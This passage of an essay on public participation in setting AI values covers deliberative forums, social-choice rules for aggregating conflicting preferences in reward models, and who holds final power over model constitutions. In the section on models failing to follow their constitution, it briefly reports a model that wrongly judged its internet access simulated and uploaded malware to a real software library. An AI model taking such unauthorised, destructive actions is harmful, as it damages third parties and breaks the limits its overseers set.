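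Private mediation also removes contact between participants. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls it "a very controlled form of deliberation", and *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic discussion. Tom's story might affect Maria less as half a sentence in a summary than if he told it to her. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, so that participants don't have to keep reading and writing. This would save Maria time, but she would not hear Tom's story at all, and her representative might misjudge what she would accept.

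A deliberative poll avoids much of this problem because it doesn't ask participants for a joint statement. After a weekend of discussion, 43% of the Americans in Meta's forum wanted humanlike chatbots and 39% did not. These figures can't serve as a rule for chatbots, but they accurately show how divided the participants were.

### Who chooses the questions

Participants can discuss only what is on the agenda, and the sponsor usually sets it. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. The proposals covered twelve topics, but not whether children should use the chatbots or whether Meta could train them on people's posts. The wording could also help the sponsor. Each proposal about past conversations said that chatbots would use them "to offer the best user experience", and none mentioned advertising. One guiding question for the 2025 forum was where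 users see the most value in AI agents, which presupposes that users find them valuable.

As a precaution, the organisers had the briefing materials checked by an advisory committee in 2023 and by reviewers including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology in 2025. Participants don't seem to have merely approved what they were shown, since they turned against the secret use of their conversations despite the friendly wording. But the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by four to nine points in all four countries. Chang and colleagues' comparison with the control groups covers only the proposals, so it is hard to tell whether good arguments, slanted materials or something else caused the rise.

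Independent checkers can correct a misleading paragraph, but they have less control over questions that are never asked. Rose, who worked on these forums at Meta, writes that companies and governments treated many early exercises as "nice to have", and that these exercises were "easily siloed away from core governance". A sponsor could partly answer this objection by letting participants add their own proposals, as Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did with Polis, and by publishing any it refuses to put to a vote.

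## Combining answers that conflict

People may still disagree after setting their own agenda and discussing it at length. Maria may still want a health chatbot to ask patients whether they want survival figures, while Tom wants it to give the figures at once. A patient who asks about a scan gets only one reply, so an aggregation rule is needed to turn the differing answers into one result. Developers who decline to choose a rule still favour one side, because they leave the chatbot as it is.

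### Three winners from the same votes

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank three options. Suppose the options are to give the figures at once, to ask first, or to leave them to a doctor.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Figures | Ask | Doctor |
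| 4 | Figures | Doctor | Ask |
| 9 | Ask | Doctor | Figures |
| 4 | Doctor | Figures | Ask |
| 2 | Doctor | Ask | Figures |

Three well-known voting rules pick three different winners:

- The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. "Doctor" wins with 25 points, against 24 for "ask" and 20 for "figures".
- *Instant runoff* removes the option with the fewest first places, which is "doctor", and passes its votes to those voters' next choices. "Figures" then beats "ask" by 12 votes to 11.
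- *Ranked pairs* compares the options two at a time. A majority prefers "figures" to "ask" (12 to 11), "ask" to "doctor" (13 to 10), and "doctor" to "figures" (15 to 8), so the majorities form a circle. The rule drops the narrowest majority, which leaves "ask" on top.

All three rules treat the voters equally, and none of them is obviously unreasonable. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer rule can escape this kind of difficulty. He considered rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking, and set four conditions:

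1. The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
2. The group ranking covers all the options and contains no circles.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

*Arrow's theorem* states that if there are three or more options, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always decides. The Borda count breaks the fourth condition in the example. It puts "ask" above "figures", but if "doctor" were removed, "figures" would win by 12 votes to 11, although nobody had changed their mind. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that a rule without dictators or vetoes must give up the fourth condition. Many rules do so, and choosing among them means deciding what matters most, such as broad acceptability or the wishes of the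 majority.

The theorem covers only rankings. If people also report how strongly they feel, other rules become possible, but people can exaggerate. Suppose two people rate a reply 6 out of 10 and a third privately thinks it deserves a 3. The third person can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by reporting a 0. The median would stay at 6 because it ignores how far a minority's ratings lie from the rest. She would therefore gain nothing by exaggerating, but a sincere 0 would not change the result either.

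### What preference training does with disagreement

Many developers apply an aggregation rule without having chosen one. In the usual form of preference training, they fit a *reward model*, which gives each reply a single score, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The standard method assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring reply *y* to reply *z* depends only on the gap between their scores, *r*:

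P(*y* preferred to *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(*y*) − r(*z*))).

The formula predicts that replies with equal scores will each win half the time, and a reply with a one-point lead will win 73% of the time. It treats disagreement as noise. If 60 annotators prefer one reply and 40 prefer the other, the formula represents them as interchangeable people who slightly favour the first reply and often waver.

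*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when annotators actually want different things, a reward model's scores rank replies by their Borda counts. A reply's Borda count here is its average chance of beating another reply from the same set. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Fitting the model adjusts each score until the reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so replies that win more often get higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

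With only two replies, the Borda count is simply a majority vote, which can be very bad for a minority. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If mentioning the grant lowers the well-being of 80 students by 1 unit each and raises that of the other 20 by 50 units each, the net gain is 920 units, but mentioning it loses the vote by 80 to 20. Annotators report which reply they prefer but not by how much, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons. They also warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

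A minority may do better when there are more replies to compare, though not always for a good reason. Suppose 60 annotators prefer a reply that gives the figures at once and 40 prefer one that asks first. If these are the only two replies, the first wins. Suppose the dataset also contains a wordier version of the second reply, and that everyone ranks it just below the shorter one.

| Reply | Wins against the other two | Average |
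|---|---|---|
| Gives the figures | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Asks first | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Asks first, wordier | 40% and 0% | 20% |

The minority now wins because somebody added a paraphrase. Halpern and colleagues consider such near-copies, or *clones*, a natural problem for language models, which can word the same answer in many ways. One remedy gives less weight to replies that are similar to many others, but its designers must decide how to measure similarity.

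Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair of replies before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule from Borda to *Copeland*, which ranks replies by how many others they beat in majority votes. The reply that gives the figures wins again because it beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so a step that looks like data cleaning has decided between the two groups.

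The Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as a known failure. Someone who cares more about agreement might not mind, because the Borda count tends to favour replies that many people find acceptable over those that a narrow majority loves. Critics complain that such replies are bland. In practice, a reward model may not follow the Borda count exactly, since it must score all replies with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that some reward models of this kind can give the lower score to a reply that every annotator prefers.

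### Requiring support from every group

Some rules count support within each group instead of among all voters together. Suppose 100 people, in groups of 60, 30 and 10, vote on three statements about the chatbot.

| Statement | Group of 60 | Group of 30 | Group of 10 | Votes | Product of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60 | 0 |
| S2 | 50% | 60% | 70% | 55 | 0.21 |
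| S3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | 0 |

S1 wins a simple approval vote, although nobody outside the largest group supports it. S2 wins under a *cross-group agreement score*, which multiplies the groups' approval rates (last column). This score has the same form as the Nash solution, with a group's approval rate in place of a person's gain. S2 also wins under a *max-min* rule, which applies Rawls's maximin to the groups' approval rates.

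Neither of these rules accounts for a group's size, so ten people can block a statement that everyone else wants. Suppose all 90 people in the larger groups approve S4 and none of the other ten do. Its product is zero, so S2 beats it with only 55 votes. This seems right if S4 would do the ten people serious harm, but not if they merely think it unnecessary, and an approval vote can't distinguish the two.

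The result also depends on how the organisers group people, as it does behind the veil of ignorance. If they combine the ten with the group of 30, S4 scores 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 and S2 scores 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.31, so S4 wins. Software can group people by how they vote, as in the public constitution experiment, but it could easily merge ten people with a larger group that votes as they do on most questions.

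Developers could use similar rules in preference training by fitting a separate reward model to each group, then training the chatbot to maximise either the product of the groups' scores, which economists call *Nash welfare*, or the lowest score, a rule known as *max-min*. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply that gives everyone 2 units of utility with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the first reply is better under both rules, because its lowest score is 2 rather than 1 and its product for one person from each half is 4 rather than 3. If the second reply gave the worse-off half 1.5 units, its product would be 4.5, making it the better reply under Nash welfare but still the worse one under max-min. Under Nash welfare, then, a large gain for one group can make up for a small loss to another, which is never possible under max-min if the losing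 group is already worst off.

Ordinary preference data don't contain enough information for either rule. If each annotator makes only one comparison, a population that hardly cares can produce the same even split as one divided between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person can be enough to tell these populations apart, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. Developers would then have to record which answers came from the same person.

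One group's scores also aren't comparable with another's. Adding 5 to every score in a group's reward model leaves its predictions unchanged, because only the gaps between scores affect them. But it could change which group has the lowest score, and so which group a max-min rule protects. Nash welfare needs a zero point for each group, like the disagreement point in a bargain, and annotators' comparisons can't supply one.

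### Making the rule explicit

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose an aggregation rule openly and apply it at a specific point in training. In their simplest proposal, a jury ranks the replies to each prompt, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. The developer could publish the rule, and others could check which replies would have won under a different rule.

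A second proposal uses a model that predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate a reply. The developer simulates a sample of people that matches the affected population and combines their predicted ratings. If the college chatbot's developer knew its annotators' incomes, it could weight low-income students by their share of all students, not just their share of its customers. It could also account for how much they wanted to hear about the grant. But the predictions would probably be least reliable for groups with few annotators, and the simulated ratings would be used without the agreement of anyone in those groups.

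Written principles need an aggregation rule too, because they can conflict. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating each principle as a voter. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared a similar method with another way of applying principles that language models had inferred from people's preferences. In one, a model read the whole list and chose between two replies. In the other, each principle that applied counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. Filtering and rewriting the principles raised agreement to 78%. A model constitution should therefore include a rule for settling conflicts.

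### Giving each group its share

A rule that picks several statements can represent both the majority and the minority. If 100 people choose ten statements, a *proportional* rule guarantees one statement to every ten people who agree on what they want to say. The smallest group in the example would get S3. If there were only five statements, a group would need 20 members to be guaranteed one, so the group of ten would not be guaranteed any.

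Someone usually has to write the statements before people can vote on them. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write new ones from people's opinions. To summarise the views of 100 people in five statements, their process works as follows:

1. The model looks for a statement that 20 people would support, and tries to make it as acceptable as possible to the least satisfied of the 20.
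2. It predicts how everyone would rate the statement, and the process assigns the statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings.
3. The process sets those 20 people aside and repeats these steps with the rest.

The result comes with a guarantee called *balanced justified representation*. If every member of a group of at least 20 people would rate some other statement, say, 5 or higher, then at least one of them rates their assigned statement 5 or higher. This is impressive because it covers any statement that anyone could write, including those nobody has thought of. But in a group of 20, the guarantee can hold even if only one person is satisfied.

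The proof also assumes that the model writes the best possible statements and predicts ratings perfectly. In a test, the model correctly predicted which of two ratings was higher 87% of the time. Fish and colleagues suggest checking the final list by letting participants vote on each other's statements as well, and rejecting the list if one of those statements reveals a neglected group.

Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion policy, using opinions from 100 Americans to write five statements and a new sample of 100 to judge them. In the second sample, 84 people thought their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 for a simpler list, made by giving GPT-4o all the opinions and asking for five statements. Much of the success therefore seems to come from allowing five statements instead of one. The researchers also used each list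 to look for groups neglected in the other. The largest such group had five members for their own list and nine for the simpler one, both well short of the 20 that would break the guarantee.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, showed that a weaker guarantee holds when the language model makes mistakes, and that it weakens gradually as the mistakes get larger. Their version limits the total length of the list instead of the number of statements. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a list with two equally long statements would make opinion look evenly divided, whereas their rule gives nine-tenths of the text to the majority view. In tests on drug reviews and an online discussion about city improvements, their method outperformed four alternatives on both satisfaction and proportionality.

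A representative list still doesn't settle what a chatbot should do, because its statements can conflict. If S3 forbids volunteering survival figures and another statement requires it, the chatbot can't follow both in one conversation. Bachmann and colleagues discuss applying proportionality to decisions over time, so that a group with 10% of the stakeholders could influence at least 10% of the decisions. This could work well if groups care about different subjects. For example, a religious minority might leave most questions to others in return for more say over how a chatbot talks about death. It works badly if one decision would seriously harm the minority and the majority insists on making that decision.

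### Lotteries and separate models

A chatbot can also vary its replies at random. When majorities form a circle, as they do among the 23 voters, a *maximal lottery* picks among the options with probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat it, on average, in a majority vote. Here the chatbot would ask first in seven conversations out of eleven, give the figures at once in three, and leave them to a doctor in one.

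*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a model towards such a lottery. It is named after the Nash equilibrium, not Nash's bargaining solution. Halpern and colleagues report that its guarantee on average utility is the best possible for anonymous comparisons. If annotators reliably choose what benefits them more, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable utility to the utility it achieves is at most about half the ratio for standard training. But a high average can hide a badly treated minority, and the lottery mixes options only when no option beats all the others. If 60 people out of 100 put "figures" first, the chatbot always gives the figures and the other 40 get nothing.

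Other methods preserve the minority's share. Halpern and three co-authors (2025) proposed fitting a small set of reward models that together reproduce the mix of preferences among annotators. A chatbot could then draw on each model in proportion, so a reply that suits a tenth of the population would appear about a tenth of the time. This suits creative writing, where people may enjoy the variety. It would be little use if a tenth of patients strongly objected to hearing survival figures, because those patients would still hear them in nine conversations out of ten.

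Those patients would do better with a chatbot of their own. Conitzer and colleagues compare this solution to diners splitting up between restaurants instead of making a minority eat somewhere they dislike. Each country could train a model on its own citizens' feedback, or organisers could collect everyone's feedback first and form the groups afterwards. Developers can even adapt a model to each user, although this might reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they see.

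Separate models, like separate norms for each group, don't help outsiders such as the landlord's tenant. A hospital also can't shortlist the same nurses by several conflicting standards. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily and conflict with each other.

### Counting people and weighing objections

Under majority rule, the outcome depends on how many people object, while on Scanlon's view of agreement it depends on how strong their objections are. Suppose a new policy for a chatbot would benefit 90 people by 1 unit each and harm ten others by 20 units each. The policy would pass a majority vote. It would fail if we added up the gains and losses, because the total loss of 200 units exceeds the total gain of 90, but it would pass if 300 people gained. It would fail Scanlon's test however many people gained.

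The cross-group score also rejects the policy if the ten count as a group and none of them approves. But it would still reject the policy if each of them lost only a tenth of a unit, even though the other 90 people would then have stronger objections to going without it. Like the copyright holders' veto, it is cruder than Scanlon's test. A more promising arrangement would settle matters such as tone by vote, and let any group that expects serious harm give its reasons to someone who can compare them with the reasons on the other side.

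People need to know whether the finished system responds to what they want, whatever rule its developer announces. Bachmann and colleagues treat the whole system as a voting rule and propose ways to test it. Testers could compare the replies the system gives with and without people's stated preferences. If everyone prefers the replies given without them, the system is handling those preferences badly. Testers could also count how often people get a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent. Equal treatment isn't enough, because a system that ignores everyone also treats them equally. Bachmann and colleagues have not run these tests, and they point out that AI systems often ignore democratic input or have no way to receive it.

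## Who decides what happens to the public's answer

A developer can count everyone's votes fairly and then ignore the result. Suppose an assembly adopts Maria's rule that a health chatbot should always mention that survival figures exist, then let the patient decide whether to hear them. Several other people can still stop or change the rule before it affects a patient.

### From the vote to the patient

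| Stage | Who can intervene | What could happen to Maria's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Researchers or their software | They shorten it to "be considerate" |
| Constitution | Its authors | They leave it out or rank another principle above it |
| Detailed guidelines | The developer's policy staff | They tell the model to refer all such questions to a doctor |
| Training | Engineers | They include no conversations about survival |
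| Product | The business that runs the chatbot | It bans the subject |
| Conversation | Nobody deliberately | The model fails to follow the rule |

None of these people needs to act in bad faith. A hospital might ban the subject because its doctors want to break bad news in person. But the assembly's members may never find out that their rule was dropped, or at which stage.

Other decisions still shape an AI system's behaviour after its constitution is written, as Anthropic's practice shows. Askell and colleagues wrote the company's January 2026 constitution for its general-access models, and note that some specialised models don't fully fit it. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the company also gives Claude supplementary instructions on sensitive subjects, including medical advice. Businesses that build products on Claude can add their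 own instructions, and under the constitution, Claude should respect their reasonable product decisions without requiring a justification.

The model may also fail to follow the constitution. Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic's internal think tank, the Anthropic Institute, told a Harvard audience in September 2026 that he could not say Claude follows it "100 percent of the time". Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) describes a case in which the model Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that its internet access was simulated and uploaded malware to a real software library. This arguably broke one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions. Even if the public fully controlled the text, someone would still need to check that the model follows it.

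Anthropic used the principles that Americans chose in 2023 in an experimental model. Its model card for Claude 3 (2024) reports that the company also used one of these principles, which encourages respect for disability rights, in its commercial models. Anthropic decided how much of the public's work reached its products.

### Who wrote the current documents

Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the 2026 constitution. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts and was mainly responsible for revising a draft from autumn 2025. Other staff contributed, and Claude models gave feedback and supplied some first-draft text. The acknowledgements also list 16 outside commenters, including AI researchers, philosophers, a bishop and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, but no survey or assembly of the public. Mint's *Why Anthropic Is Asking Religious Leaders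 About AI Consciousness* reports that the company spent months consulting religious scholars and philosophers.

Outside reviewers can notice things that staff miss. In W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Askell recalls someone pointing out that Claude avoided mentioning religion to grieving people unless they raised it first. The YouGov survey in five countries had found a similar secular tendency in 21 models. Askell told the magazine that she hoped to widen the range of people consulted as far as possible, starting with the main religious groups and political perspectives in the United States, then moving to other countries.

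The constitution relies more on hypothetical agreement. Where moral neutrality is impossible, Askell and colleagues aim for judgements that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". This is sensible, but they have to guess what those people would accept. Zittrain observed at the Harvard event that Anthropic had openly acknowledged that it had not written a constitution in the legal sense, meaning one "flowing from the governed".

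OpenAI writes and revises its Model Spec itself. It acknowledges public input from its early pilots and its 2025 study, which is more than Anthropic acknowledges for the 2026 constitution, but OpenAI staff decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt.

Microsoft published a code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. It rejects the idea of AI welfare or legal personhood, while Anthropic's constitution describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. Many people will get one position or the other on this disputed moral question depending on which product their employer bought.

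Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have promised to adopt whatever a public process decides. When Anthropic, its business customers and its users disagree about safety, Anthropic's constitution gives the final say to the company's official decision-making processes. It also states that outside forces such as government regulation can influence those processes. A government can therefore compel Anthropic to change a decision, but Anthropic is free to reject the results of a survey.

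### What the public can withhold

The bargaining problem helps explain why consultation has so little force. Suppose Maria's rule would be worth 100 units to patients but would leave the developer 4 units worse off through extra work and lost customers. The developer can refuse the rule and keep its product and profits. Since it does better by refusing, there is no bargain to make, however much patients would gain.

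Suppose the developer earns 1 unit of goodwill by consulting the public. It may earn that unit just by holding an assembly, whether or not it adopts the result. Even if it earned the goodwill only by adopting the rule, 1 unit would not cover a cost of 4. We should therefore expect consultation to change things that cost the developer little, and to affect its business model less. But if refusing the rule would lose the developer a contract worth 5 units, adopting it would leave the developer 1 unit better off than refusing.

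Members of the public rarely have anything like that contract. Participants in a paid survey could refuse to answer, but the survey company would replace them. A customer can cancel her subscription, but one cancellation hardly matters to a company with millions of customers. A tenant whose landlord used a chatbot to write an unfair lease has no subscription to cancel.

Fairness among the participants doesn't change this. The organisers could choose the assembly's members by a perfect lottery, give them equal speaking time and use an aggregation rule that protects minorities. Every member would then have an equal share of the assembly's influence, but the developer could still ignore the assembly.

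Groups have more say when they control something a developer needs. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) discusses Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that gathered recordings from speakers of te reo Māori and used them to build speech recognition. The community kept control of the recordings, so companies that wanted them had to accept its terms. Residents may have similar power where a company needs local permission for a data centre, and *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) notes that opposition to data centres is growing. But residents will probably bargain over noise, water and electricity before they bargain over a chatbot's values.

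### Participation without power

*Going Public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) provides the best direct evidence about companies, drawn from interviews with 12 industry practitioners and other experts about public participation in commercial AI laboratories. The interviewees thought participation could help make AI socially beneficial, but said that it cost a lot, that separate teams pursued it in isolation, and that companies had no incentive to be open about it. Staff also worried about exploiting participants. For general-purpose systems, which have no clear setting of use, it was also hard to know whom to ask about what.

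Groves and colleagues concluded that participation was piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the laboratories. Twelve interviews can't show how common this was, and OpenAI has since changed its Model Spec in response to a public study. That change shows that participation can have an effect, but OpenAI kept the power to decide, because it could have chosen to change nothing.

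*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Sloane, Moss and colleagues, distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images or rank replies participate as workers, often without recognition. People who answer a company's questions are consulted, and the company can end the relationship once it has what it wants. Participation as justice requires lasting relationships in which the people affected have some power. Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation presents work or consultation as if it were justice. Birhane and colleagues also warn that companies can co-opt participation to extract value from communities.

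Consultation still has value despite this criticism. If Maria's rule changes a chatbot, patients benefit even though she could not have forced the developer to adopt it. Consultation becomes window dressing when a company claims that "the public chose" its model's values without disclosing that it reserved the right to choose differently.

A graded scale makes such claims easier to check. The best-known is in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which Sherry Arnstein published in 1969 after working on American urban programmes. On the two lowest rungs (manipulation and therapy), officials try to win over or "cure" the participants. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism because officials can still ignore what people tell them. Citizens have real power over the decision only on the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).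 By this standard, the exercises run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were mostly consultation.

The democracy levels framework in *Democratic AI is Possible* applies a similar idea to AI, grading decisions by how much authority an organisation has handed to a democratic process. At the lowest level, the organisation decides alone. Higher up, the process informs the decision, and above that it makes the decision. At the highest levels, it also controls which questions are decided. An assembly with binding power over only the questions Meta chose could not have decided whether children should use the chatbots, because Meta didn't ask that question.

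Both scales measure power, so a process can score highly on them and still be unfair. If the hospital in Leeds gave its 12 recruiters complete control over the model that shortlists nurses, they would reach Arnstein's top rung while 3,000 applicants had no say. A good procedure needs fair membership as well as authority.

### Why developers keep the last word

Developers have serious reasons to treat the public's answer as advice, starting with safety. Askell and colleagues argue that flawed training could leave a model with harmful values, perhaps without anybody noticing at first, so people must be able to correct it. If Anthropic needed a public vote for every correction, a dangerous model might keep running for months.

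A company must also obey the law. An assembly might vote for a chatbot that warns women about violent men by name, but the developer could be sued for defamation, and the assembly's members would not have to pay. The public can also ask for things that conflict, such as a chatbot that always volunteers survival figures and never upsets a patient. And a majority can harm a minority, as the well-off students would if they voted against mentioning the Pell Grant.

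Finally, public processes can be slow, as the one on kidney allocation was. By the time an assembly reports, its rule about what chatbots write may barely apply to newer agents that can spend a user's money.

These reasons justify exceptions, but not letting the developer overrule the public on everything. Maria's rule is legal and coherent, and it poses no obvious danger. A developer could promise to adopt an assembly's result unless it broke the law, endangered people or contradicted another rule, and to publish its reasons whenever it refused. An outside body could judge whether the exception applied. If a danger were urgent, the developer could act at once and let that body review the decision later.

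Without such a check, a company with its own interests decides when the public is being unreasonable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that competition and limited time and resources affect Anthropic's work, and write that a wiser civilisation would develop AI with less commercial pressure. A company under that pressure may be quicker to see a safety problem in a rule that would cost it money.

A much weaker promise would at least make refusals public. *Open problems with Claude's constitution* suggests that Anthropic commit to asking Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every amendment, and to announcing when it overrides either of them. If the same promise covered an assembly, Anthropic could still reject Maria's rule, but it would have to announce that it had done so.

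### A council that controls access to contracts

Frazier proposes a way for the public to withhold federal contracts from AI developers. A "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans, representative of the country, would choose three model constitutions. Only developers that trained models on one of the three would be eligible for the contracts.

Members would serve for two years, after three months of briefings on AI. They would select constitutions but not draft them. AI companies, universities and non-profit research organisations could submit candidates, and so could members of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would analyse the candidates and evaluate models trained on them. The chosen constitutions would last two years, though CAISI could reconvene the Council sooner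 if new capabilities made one of them inadequate. Each new Council could keep, amend or replace the previous choices.

No law would force developers to take part, but Frazier expects few to give up federal contracts. He also thinks other large customers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard. A federal contract is like the contract worth 5 units in the earlier example, which makes it worthwhile to adopt a rule costing 4. Consultation offers developers no such reward and gives citizens no right to put their own text on the ballot.

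Letting developers choose among three constitutions weakens the Council's control over each developer. If only one of the three contains Maria's rule, a developer that dislikes the rule can adopt another constitution and keep its contracts. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had submitted the three winners, each company could keep using its own, but a smaller developer would have to adopt a rival's. The Council could reduce these problems by requiring certain provisions in all three constitutions, or by amending company drafts before approving them.

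The proposal also moves some of the convenor's power from companies to the government. Experts from government and industry would write the Council's training materials, and CAISI would probably vet them. CAISI would also screen the candidate constitutions for missing components and undue risks. An administration that disliked a constitution could pressure CAISI to find an undue risk in it. It helps that Frazier gives CAISI no power to choose among the constitutions, but independent review of CAISI's analyses would help more.

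The Council's authority would also apply only to models covered by the contracts, so a company could train one model for the government and another for everyone else. People in other countries would have no seats, although many of them would use models that followed the chosen constitutions.

### An assembly that neither companies nor governments control

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. They write about the speed of AI development, not the text of a constitution, but their argument is also relevant to why companies may refuse values that the public wants.

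They compare the race between laboratories, and the one between the United States and China, to a *stag hunt*. In this game, hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a laboratory would get a payoff of 4 if it and its rival both slowed down, 3 if it raced, whatever the rival did, and 0 if it slowed down alone. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, so it beats racing only if *p* is above 75%. Both laboratories would prefer to slow down together, but each might race because it doubts that the other will slow down.

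Landemore and Tang therefore think the players need assurance about each other more than they need coercion. Such assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would help with verification. But the two companies would hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival company or government might not trust the results.

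In some disputes about values, a developer may be willing to change only if its competitors do too. For example, it might be happy to stop its chatbot from flattering users, but fear losing customers if it stopped alone. A consultation run by one company can't solve this, because the result applies only to that company. A global assembly could address all the developers together, and none of them could dismiss it as a rival's publicity.

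Independence from the companies would also let members decide which questions to ask and judge developers by standards the developers had not written. But independence alone would not make anyone comply. If a developer would do better by ignoring the assembly even when all its rivals complied, assuring it that they would comply would not be enough, and someone would have to impose a penalty. The assembly would also have to persuade the US and Chinese governments that neither had captured it, which would depend on who paid for it and who selected its members.

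### A regular place in international talks

The citizens' track would link public assemblies to international meetings on AI. Researchers from the University of Sheffield, Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the ISWE Foundation published a white paper on the idea on 6 July 2026, for the opening of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The paper, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), describes three parts: local community assemblies, global forums and "docking points" that connect them.

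Climate policy already provides a precedent in the first global citizens' track on climate, which began at the COP30 summit (Connected by Data, *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*, 2026). In its *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Connected by Data asked the Dialogue to create a mandate for public participation in its future meetings. The next meeting is scheduled for 3–4 May 2027 in New York (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

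Such a track would have plenty of public opinion to carry. The campaign's case book covers more than 80 participatory exercises on AI over five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. In most of them, nobody had a duty to respond. A permanent track would give assemblies a known place to send their recommendations and let them return at the next meeting to ask what had happened, which a one-off consultation can't do.

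But the track would not let them decide. The Citizens' Track on AI mentions "hard civic power" as a source of accountability, but it asks leaders for space to "hear, consider and engage with" evidence from public deliberations, which would leave governments free to do nothing. The Dialogue is itself a place for discussion. Before Maria's rule could affect a patient by this route, governments would have to agree with it and then pass laws or persuade companies to adopt it. The track would be stronger if governments had to accept or reject each recommendation in writing by a fixed date.

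Experience at other summits supports this caution. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, found that governments had gradually opened the meetings to civil society groups and academics without giving them meaningful influence over decisions. More than 90 countries signed the declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi, but it included no way to track whether they kept its voluntary commitments.

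A permanent track could also miss the people it is meant for and mainly give another hearing to organisations that already know how to get one. In *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit*, Chagas (2026) writes that the Dialogue reaches organisations able to take part in international meetings, but not Afro-Brazilian quilombola communities in Rio de Janeiro that associate AI with surveillance. She recommends working through people communities already trust, such as teachers, health workers and women who lead local groups.

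## People who cannot bargain or speak for themselves

A trusted teacher can pass on the views of people who avoid officials, but some people affected by an AI system have never put a view into words. Suppose a care home uses an AI system to plan its staff's time. Grace, a resident, has had a severe intellectual disability since birth. She doesn't speak, has no money of her own and couldn't move to another home without help. The managers can cancel the software contract and other residents can complain, but Grace can do neither. If the system cuts her mealtimes from forty minutes to twenty, she will go hungry and nobody else will lose anything.

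### The charge against bargaining

Mutual-advantage contractarianism has trouble explaining why this would be wrong. Critics can put the charge as an argument:

1. I have a reason to follow a principle only if I do better when others follow it too.
2. Other people's compliance makes me better off only if they could otherwise harm me or refuse to help me.
3. Grace can do neither.
4. A principle that protects Grace therefore brings me nothing that the same principle without her would not, and it costs me more.
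5. So I owe Grace nothing.

Gauthier accepts much of this. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he writes that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He distinguishes them from old people, who earned their care by working earlier in life. His ban on profiting from harm to others doesn't help Grace either, because he thinks it is rational to follow the ban only with people one hopes to cooperate with.

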